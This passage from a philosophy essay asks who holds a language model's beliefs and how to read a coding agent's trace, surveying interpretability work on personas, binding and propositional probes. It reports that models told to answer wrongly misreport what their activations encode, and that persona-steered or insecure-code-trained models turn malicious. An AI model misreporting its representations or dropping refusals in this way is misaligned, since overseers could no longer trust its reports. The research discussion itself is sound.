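Chalmers himself holds that we talk to a virtual entity tied to a conversation. He compares it to the shopping cart on Amazon's website, as *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* recounts. Many machines around the world implement the cart, but it is a real thing that the customer can fill and empty. Chalmers calls the conversational entity a thread. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, quotes him as saying that a later instance succeeds an earlier one if the system passes it the earlier one's conversational history, and that a thread is a series of such successors. Runs A and B are therefore two threads, each with its own view of the parser.

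Chalmers attributes only quasi-beliefs to threads. A system has a quasi-belief if it meets the interpretationist's standard for belief, whether or not that standard is correct. As with generalized attitudes, the standard is low enough that a robot vacuum cleaner with a map of the apartment has quasi-beliefs too.

Goldstein and Lederman also attribute attitudes within a conversation, in their case to the instance, which is the model's weights together with one particular text. They suggest that instances generally want to be helpful, honest and harmless, and have whatever goals the prompt gives them. If instance A wants to help and believes that the parser is at fault, we can predict that it will edit the parser. Instances of the same model seem to differ in their beliefs. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) found that the probabilities a model states depend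 partly on which reasoning it happened to write first.

Jonathan Birch denies that anything capable of having attitudes lasts through a conversation with a language model. He calls the impression that something does last the "persisting interlocutor illusion". Each step in the conversation is a separate event, perhaps in a different data centre, and he thinks a transcript doesn't connect these events closely enough to make them one interlocutor. Similarly, if a patient saw a different doctor at every appointment, detailed notes would not make the doctors one person.

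*Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* replies that the analogy leaves out the model's weights. To match the model's situation, each new doctor would need the same brain and the same past experience as the last. It is much less clear that such doctors would lack psychological continuity, which the philosopher Derek Parfit thought was what matters in survival.

Beckmann and Butlin note that when a model processes a token, it stores two lists of numbers for later use: a key, which works like an index entry, and a value, which carries the information. When it processes later tokens, it retrieves the values whose keys are relevant to them. In Llama 3 70B, which is small by current standards, the 101st token can draw on 64,000 values from earlier tokens (8 heads × 80 layers × 100 positions), each a list of 128 numbers. When a conversation moves to another machine, the system usually recomputes the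 keys and values from the transcript, and the same weights give almost exactly the same results.

Because of this last fact, the second machine recovers the sentence "I will fix the parser" and also the earlier computations about the parser that led to it. That seems to be enough continuity for an instance to keep an intention until it reruns the tests, at least if it has intentions at all. So the fact may help Birch less than it might seem to, even though it means that the transcript and the weights already fix everything the links carry.

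The thread and the instance differ when the service switches models partway through a conversation. The new model can't use the previous model's keys and values, so it computes its own from the text. Beckmann and Butlin illustrate this with Claude, which was writing a rhyme for "grab it" and had a representation of "rabbit" active before it began the second line. If another model had taken over after that line's opening words, "His hunger", it might have aimed for a different rhyme. They conclude that such a conversation contains two minds in succession, while Chalmers counts a single thread.

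If the switch comes after line 3, then on the thread view the same agent makes the plan and carries it out. On the instance view, the new model is more like someone who finds a colleague's to-do list and works through it. A representationalist has good reason to prefer the instance view, because the internal states behind the plan are gone. For an interpretationist, the thread may be just as good a candidate for having the intention, provided the new model behaves as the old one would have.

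Congdon objects that one could alternate between two models at every token and probably still get a coherent answer. He concludes that threads, if they exist at all, are very short. He also mentions models that send different tokens through different sets of weights. Beckmann and Butlin have an answer to this second case, because such models share the attention layers, which link the tokens. Alternating between two separate models is harder for the instance view to explain, because neither instance would have written line 3 by itself.

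An instance can contradict itself. If run A produced one line stating that the parser was at fault and the next stating that it was fine, with no sign of a change of mind, the conflict would be within one thinker.

### The character as the thinker

A different answer builds on Jacob Andreas's *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022). Models learn from text by many people who disagree with each other, so Andreas doesn't expect a model as a whole to have coherent beliefs. But knowing what a document's author believes and wants helps to predict how the document will continue. Andreas argues that models can infer such properties from the text and use them to generate what comes next. According to this answer, the model writes line 1 because a competent programmer who had seen this code would probably write it, and the belief belongs to that programmer.

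In *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023), Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds suggest thinking of a chatbot as playing a character or, more exactly, as keeping open a range of characters that fit the conversation so far. Their example is the game of twenty questions, in which the model says that it has thought of an object and answers questions about it. If the user asks for the object several times from the same point in the game, the model may name a different one each time, all consistent with its earlier answers. A person who had really chosen an object would name the same one every time.

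On the role-play view, "the assistant intends to fix the parser" is like "Hamlet intends to avenge his father", which is true in the play whether or not the actor intends any such thing. The character lasts as long as the text keeps presenting it and can come back in another conversation. Runs A and B resemble two versions of a play in which the hero reaches different conclusions, so nobody has contradicted himself. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024) recommends this framing to avoid both credulity and scepticism. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) likewise describe the AI assistant as roughly a character in a story that the model generates, though they think further training singles out and refines this character.

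One objection to comparing the model to an actor is that an actor has beliefs of her own and goes home after the performance. An actor playing a surgeon won't operate on anyone, but the model really does edit the parser, and it may never stop playing the assistant. If the role covers everything the model does, it is hard to see what calling it a role adds. Birch compares chatbots to Frodo Baggins, but Frodo can't answer our questions or change our files. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (Keeling and Street, 2026) defends the view that characters can have minds, against Birch. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds themselves accept that the effects are real. They say that a user who has sent money to a fraudster will take little comfort from learning that the chatbot was only playing a part.

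Defenders of the role-play view can reply that real effects show only that something real produced them. A real model can edit a file while playing a programmer who wants to edit it. They can also point out that the model's role changes easily. Congdon notes that telling a model to act as a villain immediately reverses its quasi-beliefs. A single sentence would not do this to someone who had played a surgeon all her life and had no other convictions.

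This reply works better for some characters than for others. Beckmann and Butlin cite Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), who found that models could play historical figures convincingly while their internal representations of what is true stayed largely the same. In these cases, something distinct from the character remains, as it does when an actor plays a part. By contrast, training a model on a narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, can make it malicious in general, and this training changes its representations of truth more broadly. Similarly, an assistant that is only playing Voldemort refuses harmful requests, but a model that researchers have pushed more deeply into the character does not.

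The answer therefore depends partly on whether the model shows any sign of an opinion that differs from the character's. If the model blames the parser only when the user asks it to play a careless programmer, line 1 probably expresses only the character's belief. If it blames the parser by default and acts accordingly, there is no other opinion to contrast with the assistant's, and the comparison with an actor is much weaker. Shanahan also suggests, in *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024), that giving an agent a longer life and a persistent memory could narrow the gap between playing a role and having the real thing.

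### Characters with a basis in the activations

Beckmann and Butlin think that a few characters, which they call personas, are stable enough to help pick out minds. Their evidence comes from directions in activation space, a space with many dimensions in which the activations at a given layer are a single point. Moving the point in some directions changes the character the model presents.

In one of the studies they cite, Lu and colleagues (2026) had models answer questions in 275 roles and averaged the activations for each role. Four directions accounted for 70% of the variation between roles in Gemma 2 27B, while it took 19 in Llama 3.3 70B. The main direction ran from roles like teacher and librarian to roles like ghost and demon. When a long conversation led a model to claim that it was conscious, its activations drifted away from the assistant's end of this direction, and pushing them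 back stopped the claims.

Beckmann and Butlin then ran a small experiment on such a conversation. They changed only the stored keys and values for what the model had already written, shifting them along this direction. Before the change, Qwen 3 32B answered "who are you?" by calling itself a ghost in the machine in all ten tries. Afterwards it called itself a language model every time. So the character at one point in a conversation seems to depend partly on stored traces of the character at earlier points.

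They propose two new bearers of attitudes. The instance-persona is the part of an instance during which one persona is active. The model-persona is the set of mechanisms in a model that produce a persona's behaviour, wherever that persona appears. The difference between an instance and an instance-persona matters if, after line 3, a user talks the model out of its assistant persona and the model never reruns the tests. If the plan belonged to the instance, the instance has dropped it, but if it belonged to the instance-persona, its bearer no longer exists.

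The instance view seems better when an instance changes persona. Beckmann and Butlin compare this change to the case of Phineas Gage, a railway worker whose character changed after an iron rod went through his brain, but whom most people still regard as the same person. The new persona also has access to everything the old one stored, including any representation of the plan. But an instance that changes persona may have no coherent set of desires over the whole conversation, which makes it harder to predict.

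The model-persona view requires personas to have natural boundaries that let one recognise the same persona in different conversations. The evidence for such boundaries is still partial, and the finding that only a few directions matter comes from one study of three open models.

### The larger system

A coding agent also has files, tools and sometimes notes that it keeps between conversations. Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in "The Extended Mind" (1998) that such things can be part of a thinker. Their example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and relies on a notebook as other people rely on memory. They say that if the notebook gives a museum's address, Otto believes the museum is there even before he looks it up.

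Similarly, the agent might save line 3 in its notes, and a new instance might read it the next day and carry on. The larger system could then keep an intention for longer than any single conversation lasts. The comparison with Otto holds only if new instances routinely rely on the notes. If they check each note as they would a stranger's report, the notes are only evidence.

Contradictions also have practical consequences when runs share a memory. Suppose runs A and B work on the same files. Run A corrects the parser, while run B makes the display code swap the day and the month. Either change alone would make 03/04 display as 3 April, but together they make the date wrong again.

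### Who believes what after the two runs

| Bearer | How long it lasts | What it believes about the parser | Does it contradict itself? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weights | Until the developer retires them | Nothing new | No, though they can produce either answer |
| One machine | Perhaps years, but perhaps only one step of the conversation | Whatever it is computing at the time | Perhaps, if it handles both runs |
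| An instance | One conversation with one model | At fault in A, fine in B | No, there are two thinkers |
| A thread | One conversation, even if the model changes | At fault in A, fine in B | No, there are two thinkers |
| A character in a role play | As long as the text presents it | At fault in one story, fine in the other | No, there are two stories |
| An instance-persona | Until the persona changes | At fault in A, fine in B | No, there are two thinkers |
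| A model-persona | As long as the model can produce the persona | At fault in one branch, fine in the other | Yes, between branches |
| The larger system | As long as its memory | Both, if both runs save their conclusions | Yes, until it reconciles them |

To make the contradiction in a model-persona less worrying, Beckmann and Butlin imagine two users who tell the same persona incompatible things about a recent event. One mind believes both, but in separate branches, and they find this no stranger than a person believing different things at different times. In each case, different experiences explain the different beliefs. That explanation is less convincing for runs A and B, which had the same evidence and differed only in a chance draw. A closer comparison would be a person who thinks about a problem twice, reaches opposite conclusions, and never finds out that she did.

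For a single trace, the instance is usually the best choice. It lasts long enough to carry out a plan like line 3, and what it believes can depend on what it found in the code. Choosing the instance also makes it clear that run B doesn't show that the instance in run A was insincere or inconsistent.

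## Working out what a sentence in the trace means

A tourist who reads aloud from a Hungarian phrasebook can say that his suitcase is missing without knowing what he has said. Hungarian speakers give the sentence its public meaning, but the tourist has no thought with the same content. A model could likewise write line 1 ("The dates come out wrong because the parser reads the month first") without having a thought with that content. Before asking whether the model believes line 1, we need to know whether the sentence is about the parser when a model writes it, and whether some state inside the model is about the parser too. A model could also represent the fault correctly but describe it wrongly.

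### The public meaning of line 1

In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad pointed out that nobody could learn a first language from a dictionary, because each definition leads only to more words. A model that learns only from text seems to be in the same position. Millière and Buckner describe the worry that it can learn which tokens are likely to follow which others without ever connecting any of them to the things they stand for. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller concluded in 2020 that such a model cannot learn meaning or produce genuinely meaningful text. If they are right, line 1 means something only because a reader interprets it as meaningful.

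The usual reply comes from externalism, the view that what a word refers to depends partly on things outside the speaker. Saul Kripke argued that a name refers to its bearer through a chain of uses going back to when the bearer was first given the name. Someone who knows only that Feynman was a physicist still refers to Feynman when they use his name, and someone who wrongly thinks that Einstein invented the atomic bomb still refers to Einstein. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen (2024) apply this to language models. If a model counts as a member of the community whose text it learned from, its words could refer to the same things as the community's, even if it gets many facts about them wrong.

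Line 1 depends on two such connections. One links the word "parser", through the training data, to the programmers who introduced it. The other links "the parser" to one function in this user's program, which was probably not in the training data. This second connection runs through the conversation, because the program's code is part of the text the model is working from. It is much shorter than the chain between a model and Feynman, so line 1 is one of the easier cases for an externalist.

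Kripke also required that someone who picks up a name intend to use it for the same thing as the person she got it from. If this requirement applies to a model, we would have to know that the model has intentions before we could say what its sentences mean. Millière and Buckner describe several ways to avoid this problem. Steffen Koch argues that a model's design takes the place of the intention, since developers build models to reproduce existing patterns of use. Jessica Pepp drops the requirement and points out that people can refer to things involuntarily. Emma Borg holds that a model's words keep their standard meaning through deference to the community, although the model has no understanding of its own. Each of these replies would let a reader say what line 1 means without first determining what the model thinks. They all assume that the tokens a model produces count as the same words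 that people use, which is open to dispute.

According to conceptual role semantics, a word gets its meaning from its connections with other concepts, so meaning need not start with reference. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argue that models learn these connections from text, and they note that "perpetual motion machine" is meaningful although no such machines exist. But it is unclear whether statistical connections between tokens are of the right kind. Ned Block's original version of the theory also required the connections to lead from perception to action. A coding agent, which reads and edits files, comes a little closer to meeting that requirement than a chatbot.

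Leighton (2025), in *Do LLMs Speak?*, thinks the answer depends on the framework one adopts. A fuel gauge represents the level in the tank because it is physically connected to the tank, whereas language represents the world through the people who use it. Some philosophers think a model's sentences mean something as long as people take them up and use them. Others also require something behind the sentence, such as an intention or a causal link. Line 1 easily meets the first standard, since the user can open the parser and check whether it reads the month first. But a fixed error message such as "Date format not recognised" also meets it, so meeting this standard does not show that a program has thoughts about dates.

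### Names that the model makes up

Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald compare language models to libraries rather than librarians. On their view, which they call bibliotechnism, a model is a cultural technology whose output gets its meaning from text that people wrote. A photocopy of a letter is meaningful in much the same way, although the photocopier has no attitudes. This would account for line 1 without appealing to beliefs or intentions.

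Lederman and Mahowald themselves raise a difficulty for the view, the "novel reference problem". Models seem able to introduce new names, for example for the parts of a picture they have just drawn out of typed characters. In a trace, a model might write, "I'll put the corrected version in a new function, fix_b." Nobody has used "fix_b" for that function before, and the function doesn't exist yet. The training data can explain why the name looks like a typical function name, but not why it stands for this function, because there is no earlier use from which it could inherit that reference.

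Their solution is to add interpretationism. If the best way to explain the model's behaviour is to say that it intends "fix_b" to name the corrected version, then it has that intention. The behaviour could well support this, since the model might go on to define a function under that name, call it in the right places and leave the old one alone. But the library comparison began as an account of how a model's text could be meaningful without attitudes, and it no longer covers the hardest cases, which now depend on the model having intentions.

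Pepp suggests that reference to new things might rest on "basic reference", an ability, independent of language, to have a particular object in mind. This is less demanding than an intention, and a model might have it through processing its input and what it has already written. The philosopher Fintan Mallory accepts that a model's sentences are literally meaningless and says we treat them as meaningful in a kind of make-believe.

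The problem is smaller in code, because once the file defines fix_b, the rules of the programming language determine which function the name calls, whatever anyone intended. The problem remains until the model writes the definition. Whether Pepp's suggestion works before then depends on whether the model is keeping track of the function it is about to write, and we can't learn that from the public meaning of its words.

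### What makes an internal state about the parser

Some researchers suspect that the tokens in a trace may not function for the model as their English meaning suggests, which is another reason to look at the model's internal states. Millière and Buckner say that theories of what such states represent have converged on two conditions. The information condition concerns the state's causes. A pattern of activations can represent that the parser reads the month first only if it reliably occurs when the parser does so. The use condition concerns the state's effects. The pattern must also guide what the model does next in a way that suits a parser that reads the month first.

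Chalmers observes that accounts of representation based on information work well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as addition or democracy. Accounts based on use handle abstract concepts better but often don't determine exactly what a state represents. Philosophers therefore increasingly appeal to both information and use.

A representation must also be capable of being wrong, and the two conditions together don't guarantee this. Suppose a state in a frog's brain usually occurs when a fly passes, but sometimes when a bee does. If the state represents whatever causes it, it represents "fly or bee", and the frog is never mistaken. Similarly, if the pattern also occurs when a comment in the code mentions American dates, we could say that it represents "the parser reads the month first or a comment mentions American dates", and the model would be right every time.

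The standard answer is that a state represents what it is supposed to track, and its history of selection determines what that is. Evolution favoured the frog's state because it helped frogs catch flies, so if a bee triggers it, the frog has mistaken the bee for a fly. A language model's history of selection is its training.

Millière and Buckner show how to test a claim of this kind with a simple example, whether a model represents a sentence's subject as singular or plural when it chooses the verb. The test has three parts:

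1. Researchers record the model's activations for sentences whose subject they know to be singular or plural, and train a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell the two apart. If the probe succeeds on new sentences, the activations carry the information.
2. They then remove this information and leave the rest intact. If the model used to get the verb right and now gets it wrong, it was relying on the information. One study from 2022 found that erasing number in this way does impair agreement.
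3. Finally, they look at the model's mistakes. Suppose that it continues "The key to the cabinets" with "are". If the probe reads the subject as plural, and pushing the activations towards singular changes the verb to "is", there is good (though not conclusive) evidence that the model had misrepresented the subject.

The third part depends on a prior theory of what the state is for. Without one, the plural reading would be just another cause of the verb and would be neither correct nor incorrect.

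Grammatical number is a property of text, and training a model to predict text clearly rewards it for tracking number. It is less obvious that training selects states for tracking anything outside text. Dimitri Mollo and Raphaël Millière argue that later training can do this, because people who rate a model's answers favour factually accurate ones. The case looks even stronger for code, where developers can reward a model when its program passes the tests. A state that tracks the order in which a function reads the parts of a date would help the model write a program that passes, regardless of how programmers talk about dates. So there is some reason to think that such a state, if the model has one, is about what the function does. Cameron Buckner argues instead that a state's content depends on what the system's own error correction is making it a better indicator of. On that theory, we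 would look at how the model responds when its tests fail rather than at its past training.

Externalism applies to internal states as well as to words. Suppose two users upload identical copies of the program and the model produces the same text for both. The activations would be the same, but each run would be about a different parser. Chalmers suggests that an interpreter who can't consult the environment can often use narrow content, which depends only on internal states. For example, "the clear liquid around here" can usually replace "water". Here, "the function in this program that reads the dates" would be enough to predict either run's edits.

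### How the parts of a content fit together

Line 1 means that the parser reads the month first, not that the display code does. A model that represents the parser, the display code and both orders of day and month still has to represent which code uses which order.

This is part of an old dispute about neural networks. Someone who understands "Jerry loves Paul" can also understand "Paul loves Jerry", and people can understand any number of sentences they have never seen before. The classic explanation is compositionality, the principle that the meaning of a whole depends on the meanings of its parts and how they combine. In 1988, Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks either fail to explain these abilities or explain them only by implementing a traditional system of symbols and rules, in which case the network adds nothing to the explanation of thought.

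Behavioural tests haven't settled the matter. Millière and Buckner report that standard transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, recombine familiar words almost perfectly in familiar kinds of sentence, but in 2022 failed almost completely when a test required new structures, such as more deeply nested phrases. Later work traced some of this failure to accidental features of the tests. In 2023, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained a transformer on many small invented tasks, and it followed new instructions as accurately as people did. But critics found that trivial changes still made it fail.

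Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, looked inside the models instead. They gave LLaMA 30B short texts that placed, for example, Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, and asked which city one of them lived in. They proposed that the model attaches the same label to Alice and France and another label to Bob and Thailand, and that it does so by adding vectors (lists of numbers). If Z stands for the activations at a word, then

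Z(Alice) = f(Alice) + b₀ and Z(France) = g(France) + c₀,

where f and g give the part that depends on the word, and b₀ and c₀ mark the first pair. Bob and Thailand get b₁ and c₁.

If this is right, swapping the labels should change who lives where without changing any of the names. Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between c₀ and c₁ from 500 samples, then added it to the activations for the first country and subtracted it from those for the second. The model's accuracy fell from at least 99% to 3% or less, because it now placed Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris. When they swapped the people's labels too, the two changes cancelled out and accuracy returned to at least 97%. Random vectors of the same size had no effect. Labels taken from a task about coloured shapes also worked fairly well in a version with three people, giving 71% accuracy where guessing would give 33%, so the labels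 don't seem specific to one subject. Feng and Steinhardt say for brevity that the model "believes" a text when it answers accordingly, but they add in a footnote that they don't claim it has beliefs in the human sense.

Longer texts are messier. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) studied nine models with up to 72 billion parameters. One of its texts says that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and asks what Tim loves. A second says that Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and asks what Ann loves. The researchers copied the activations at the end of the second text into the model while it was answering the first. If these activations encode "the second pair", the model should now answer "jam". If they encode "whatever goes with Ann", it should answer "ale", and if they point directly to the word "pie", it should answer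 "pie".

Gemma 2 2B used all three mechanisms. In lists of twenty groups, each with three items instead of two, it relied mostly on position for groups at the beginning and end of the list, but position explained only about 20% of its answers for groups in the middle, where the other two mechanisms mattered more. When none of the three predicted its answer, the answer tended to come from a group near the one that position indicated. So if a trace about a program with twenty functions names the wrong one as faulty, the model may have represented the right function as reading the month first but retrieved the name of a nearby function.

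These findings show that the model can pair the same parts in different ways, which is part of what Fodor and Pylyshyn required. Researchers still dispute whether the models therefore implement a traditional symbol system. In a written sentence, "Alice" is a separate symbol with its own place, whereas the model adds the name and its label into a single activation vector. An experimenter can still alter either the name or the label without changing the other.

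### Reading out whole propositions

Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, used these labels to turn activations into a list of propositions. Their texts describe two people, each with a country, a job and a favourite food. To arrive at LivesIn(Greg, Italy), the method goes through the following steps:

1. A probe for names finds where the activations represent "Greg" and any other name.
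2. A probe for countries finds "Italy", and two more probes find jobs and foods.
3. A measure of similarity between labels picks the name that best matches "Italy".
4. Since "Italy" is a country, the method fills in LivesIn.

They trained the probes on simple sentences, then tested them on short stories and Spanish translations of those stories. For comparison, they also questioned the model, Tulu 2 13B. In another test, they began each text with the instruction "Always answer the opposite." The figures show how often each method got all six propositions right.

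| Text | Asking the model | Probes | Asking, after the instruction | Probes, after the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple sentences | 100% | 97% | 7% | 98% |
| Short stories | 93% | 55% | 4% | 55% |
| Spanish translations | 40% | 26% | 6% | 24% |

The probes do clearly worse than asking the model directly, unless the model has a reason to answer wrongly. In that case, its answers change but the probes' readings barely change. Feng and colleagues take this as evidence that a model can represent a text correctly and still misreport it. If they are right, a false sentence in a trace doesn't show that the model has a false representation. But the model was following an instruction, so the result doesn't show how often a model misreports unprompted.

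The method detects less than the proposition LivesIn(Greg, Italy) suggests. It infers the relation from the fact that Italy is a country, without looking for anything in the activations that corresponds to living somewhere. This works because the only relation people have to countries in these texts is living in them. The method has no way to distinguish "Greg lives in Italy" from "Greg left Italy" or "Greg has never lived in Italy". The similarity measure also did not reliably distinguish the second person from the third when a text described three.

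It wouldn't distinguish "Jason loves Patty" from "Patty loves Jason" either, since both sentences pair the same two people. Feng and colleagues leave this kind of structure, in which each thing has a role, to future work. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also drew people and foods from separate sets, so their experiments don't test it. The evidence so far is that models represent which things go together. Someone who thinks propositions have ordered parts needs evidence that models also represent roles, and so does anyone who wants to know whether the model represents the parser as calling the display code or the reverse.

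The experiments can show that a description in terms of parts fits how the model stores the information, which is a practical reason for using one. Even if they succeeded completely, they would not prove that propositions themselves have parts. A map and a sentence can give the same location for a town, although only the sentence has a subject and a verb. In the same way, the model's representation could have separable parts while the proposition it represents is just a set of possible worlds.

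### If the model has something more like a map

Chalmers allows for contents that don't have the form of sentences. A mouse's map of its surroundings can be accurate or inaccurate, but it isn't obviously a list of statements. He suggests we could describe such contents as sets of possible worlds or as spatial structures, and he counts attitudes with these contents among the generalized attitudes.

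The model trained on Othello may have something of this kind. The geometry of its activations corresponds to the board, and when researchers changed its representation of one square, it output moves that were legal on the altered board. One can read off from the activations that there is a black tile on e4, that e4 and d4 have different colours, that black holds more than ten squares, and indefinitely many other statements. The model need not store any of these separately.

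A model could represent the user's program in a similar way, as a layout of functions with data passing between them. Line 1 would then be one of many accurate descriptions of that layout, and looking for a state that meant exactly what line 1 means would be pointless. We could still ask whether line 1 is true according to the layout. But a map has no obvious way of showing that the fault lies in either the parser or the display code, or that there would be no fault if the file had come from the old system (line 2).

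A map also suggests that everything in it is consistent, which we shouldn't assume. Millière and Buckner cite later work suggesting that the Othello model relies on a "bag of heuristics", a large number of local rules that sometimes conflict. If the language model handles the user's program in a similar way, its edits to the code and its predictions of test results may imply different things about the parser.

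### When several contents fit equally well

W. V. Quine imagined a linguist who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. The word could mean "rabbit", but it could also mean "undetached part of a rabbit", because one is never there without the other. Quine thought that several translations would fit all the evidence about behaviour, and that no further fact would make one of them the correct one.

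We can do the same to line 1 by taking "the parser" to stand for the file that contains the parser, and "reads the month first" to mean "contains a parser that reads the month first". As long as the parser is always in exactly one file, the sentence is true in the same circumstances as before, and anything the model does that fits one reading fits the other. The two readings give the model the same belief if propositions are sets of possible worlds, but different beliefs if propositions have parts. This sort of indeterminacy is therefore mainly a problem for the view that propositions have parts.

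Other rival readings differ about more than parts. For example, the same edit could fit either a wish to fix the dates or a wish to please the user. Chalmers also finds it tricky to say whether a language model's attitudes are mainly about words or also about the world. The state behind line 1 could be about the parser, or about what programmers would usually say of code like this. An investigator can tell these two readings apart by adding a code comment that wrongly says the day comes first. If the model ignores the comment and goes by what the code does, it isn't just tracking what people say.

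*Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, written for a 2026 conference, argues that indeterminacy threatens Chalmers's plan to log a system's attitudes. For an interpretationist, several incompatible sets of attitudes may make equally good sense of a system's behaviour and internal organisation. The log would then have no unique sequence of beliefs and desires to record. Its contents would depend on choices the interpreter had already made, so it would be useful but would not reveal what the system thinks.

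The abstract suggests either giving up interpretationism or finding constraints strict enough to leave only one interpretation. The first option would mean relying on what causes a state and what training selected it to track. That helps when rival readings differ in practice, as with the misleading comment. It doesn't help with the parser and its file, because whatever carries information about one also carries information about the other. The second option could mean assuming ideal rationality, which would rule out some readings, but models are often not rational enough for that assumption to be safe. David Lewis proposed instead that, other things being equal, an interpretation is better if it assigns more natural contents. This favours the parser over the file that contains it, although one can ask why a model's thoughts should be about whatever strikes us as natural.

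Donald Davidson was less troubled by indeterminacy. He compared rival interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which use different numbers to record the same temperatures. The comparison suits the parser and its file well. It also applies to people, since Quine's argument was about human speakers, and few of us conclude from it that there is no fact about what other people think.

We can use the comparison to tell which differences between two logs matter. If one log records that the model had a belief about the parser and the other records a belief about the file, they may be describing the same state in different ways. But if one records that the model expects 03/04 to come out as 4 March and the other records that it expects 3 April, the logs conflict on something we can test.

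## Telling belief from supposition and from mere wording

An interpreter can know what every sentence in a trace means and still not know which ones the model believes. Line 1 ("The dates come out wrong because the parser reads the month first") and line 2 ("Suppose the file came from the old system; then the day would come first") both contain clauses that can be true or false, but only line 1 presents its clause as true. Gottlob Frege distinguished the content of a sentence from its force, which is what a speaker does with that content, such as asserting it or asking whether it is true.

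### Force and content

A programmer might argue, "If the file came from the old system, the day comes first. The file came from the old system. So the day comes first." She asserts that the file came from the old system in her second sentence but not in her first, where the same words follow "if". Her argument is valid only if those words have the same content both times, so asserting a claim can't be part of the claim's content.

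Frege's logical notation had a special stroke to mark asserted sentences. Ordinary language has nothing as reliable, and Donald Davidson argued that it never could, because actors and jokers would use any such sign too. The word "suppose" is not a reliable sign of supposition either, since a model can pick it up by imitation, and suppositions often appear in traces without it, for example under a heading like "Case 1".

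Any real difference between lines 1 and 2 must therefore lie in how the model uses them afterwards. A person who supposes something reasons from it for a while and then drops it, keeping only the conditional. She doesn't offer it when someone asks what she knows, and she may suppose the opposite a minute later. An investigator could interrupt the trace after line 2 and ask the model where the file came from. If it answers "the old system" without any evidence, it is now treating its supposition as a fact, whereas if it answers that it doesn't know, it has kept the supposition separate from what it treats as fact.

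Some sentences in a trace may express neither belief nor supposition. A model might write "Let me double-check this" because such sentences often appear at that point in its training text, and then check nothing. Line 1 could also be mere wording, if the model would have continued in exactly the same way without it.

### What makes a sentence an assertion

Philosophers have mostly studied force through assertion, the act of putting something forward as true. Line 4 of the example ("I changed the parser because it was reading the month first") is the most likely to be an assertion, because the model addresses it to the user.

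One account ties assertion to belief. Liars assert what they don't believe, so the account usually requires only that speakers be able to believe or disbelieve what they say. *Chatting with Bots* (Williams and Bayne 2024) quotes the philosopher Bernard Williams, who tied assertion to "deciding to say something which does or does not mirror what you believe". If this is right, we can't call line 4 an assertion until we know whether models have beliefs.

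Paul Grice and P. F. Strawson looked instead at the effect a speaker intends to have on a hearer. Someone who asserts that it is raining intends her hearer to believe it. She also intends him to recognise that intention, and to believe her partly because he recognises it. To assert line 4, the model would need intentions about what the user believes and about how the user interprets the model's intentions.

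Robert Brandom and others treat assertion as a commitment. A speaker who asserts something takes responsibility for it, so she should defend it if challenged and withdraw it if she can't. Related accounts define assertion by a rule, such as "assert only what you know" or "assert only what you believe". Supposing something, as in line 2, brings no such responsibility.

Williams and Bayne think there is a serious case that chatbots assert things. Chatbots give reasons, mostly avoid contradicting themselves, and take back what they can't support. They also seem to switch between kinds of speech act. People complain that a model "hallucinates" when it presents falsehoods as facts, but not when it writes a short story they asked for. Chatbots are also arguably meant to be informative.

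None of this proves that language models assert anything. If ants happened to trace the words "N'Djamena is the capital of Chad" in the sand, they would not be asserting it, and neither is someone who says it to test a microphone.

### Arguments that models cannot assert

Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, set two requirements for a system to make assertions. First, its outputs must have the function of describing how things are. A model that has only learned to continue text fails this requirement, but one fine-tuned to give correct answers may meet it. Second, those who deal with the system must be able to sanction it. Williams and Bayne explain that this means listeners keep track of the system's credibility, the system is sensitive to this tracking, and losing credibility is bad for it.

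Butlin and Viebahn think models fail at the last of these steps. They imagine a thermometer with a button for reporting wrong readings. After enough complaints, it cleans and recalibrates itself. The thermometer responds to what people think of its readings, but nobody can sanction it, because it has no interests that a bad reputation could harm. To have interests, a system would probably have to be conscious or care about something.

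If they are right, line 4 is not an assertion, at least for now. But line 1 may still express a belief, just as a hermit who has stopped caring about his reputation can still believe that it is raining. It is also unclear who would bear the required sanction, since poor ratings may change the weights used in later conversations but don't affect the instance that wrote line 4.

Tiehen, in *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts*, published in 2026, argues from what models can understand. He relies on the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who holds that no system can learn what causes what from statistical associations alone. Church records from Murcia in Spain, covering 1600 to 1836, illustrate the problem. The probability of rain on a given day was 71% higher if the local church had prayed for rain in the previous month. In Pearl's notation,

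P(rain | prayer) > P(rain),

but this does not imply that

P(rain | do(prayer)) > P(rain),

where "do" means that somebody intervenes and prays regardless of the weather. The likely explanation is that droughts led people to pray and also tended to end in rain.

Tiehen's argument then runs as follows:

1. Language models learn only associations, so they do not understand causation.
2. Belief, desire and intention are causal notions. To understand them, one has to grasp, for example, that beliefs and desires together cause actions.
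3. Models therefore have no concept of belief.
4. Asserting something requires an intention to produce a belief in a hearer.
5. Models therefore cannot assert anything.

He does not deny that models have beliefs or intentions. His claim is that they can't have any that are about mental states.

Many models do well on tests of whether they can work out what others believe. GPT-4 correctly predicted that Alice would look for a file in the folder where she had left it, even though Bob had secretly moved it. Tiehen replies that a model could succeed by learning how words like "believe" and "look for" occur together, without any causal theory of minds.

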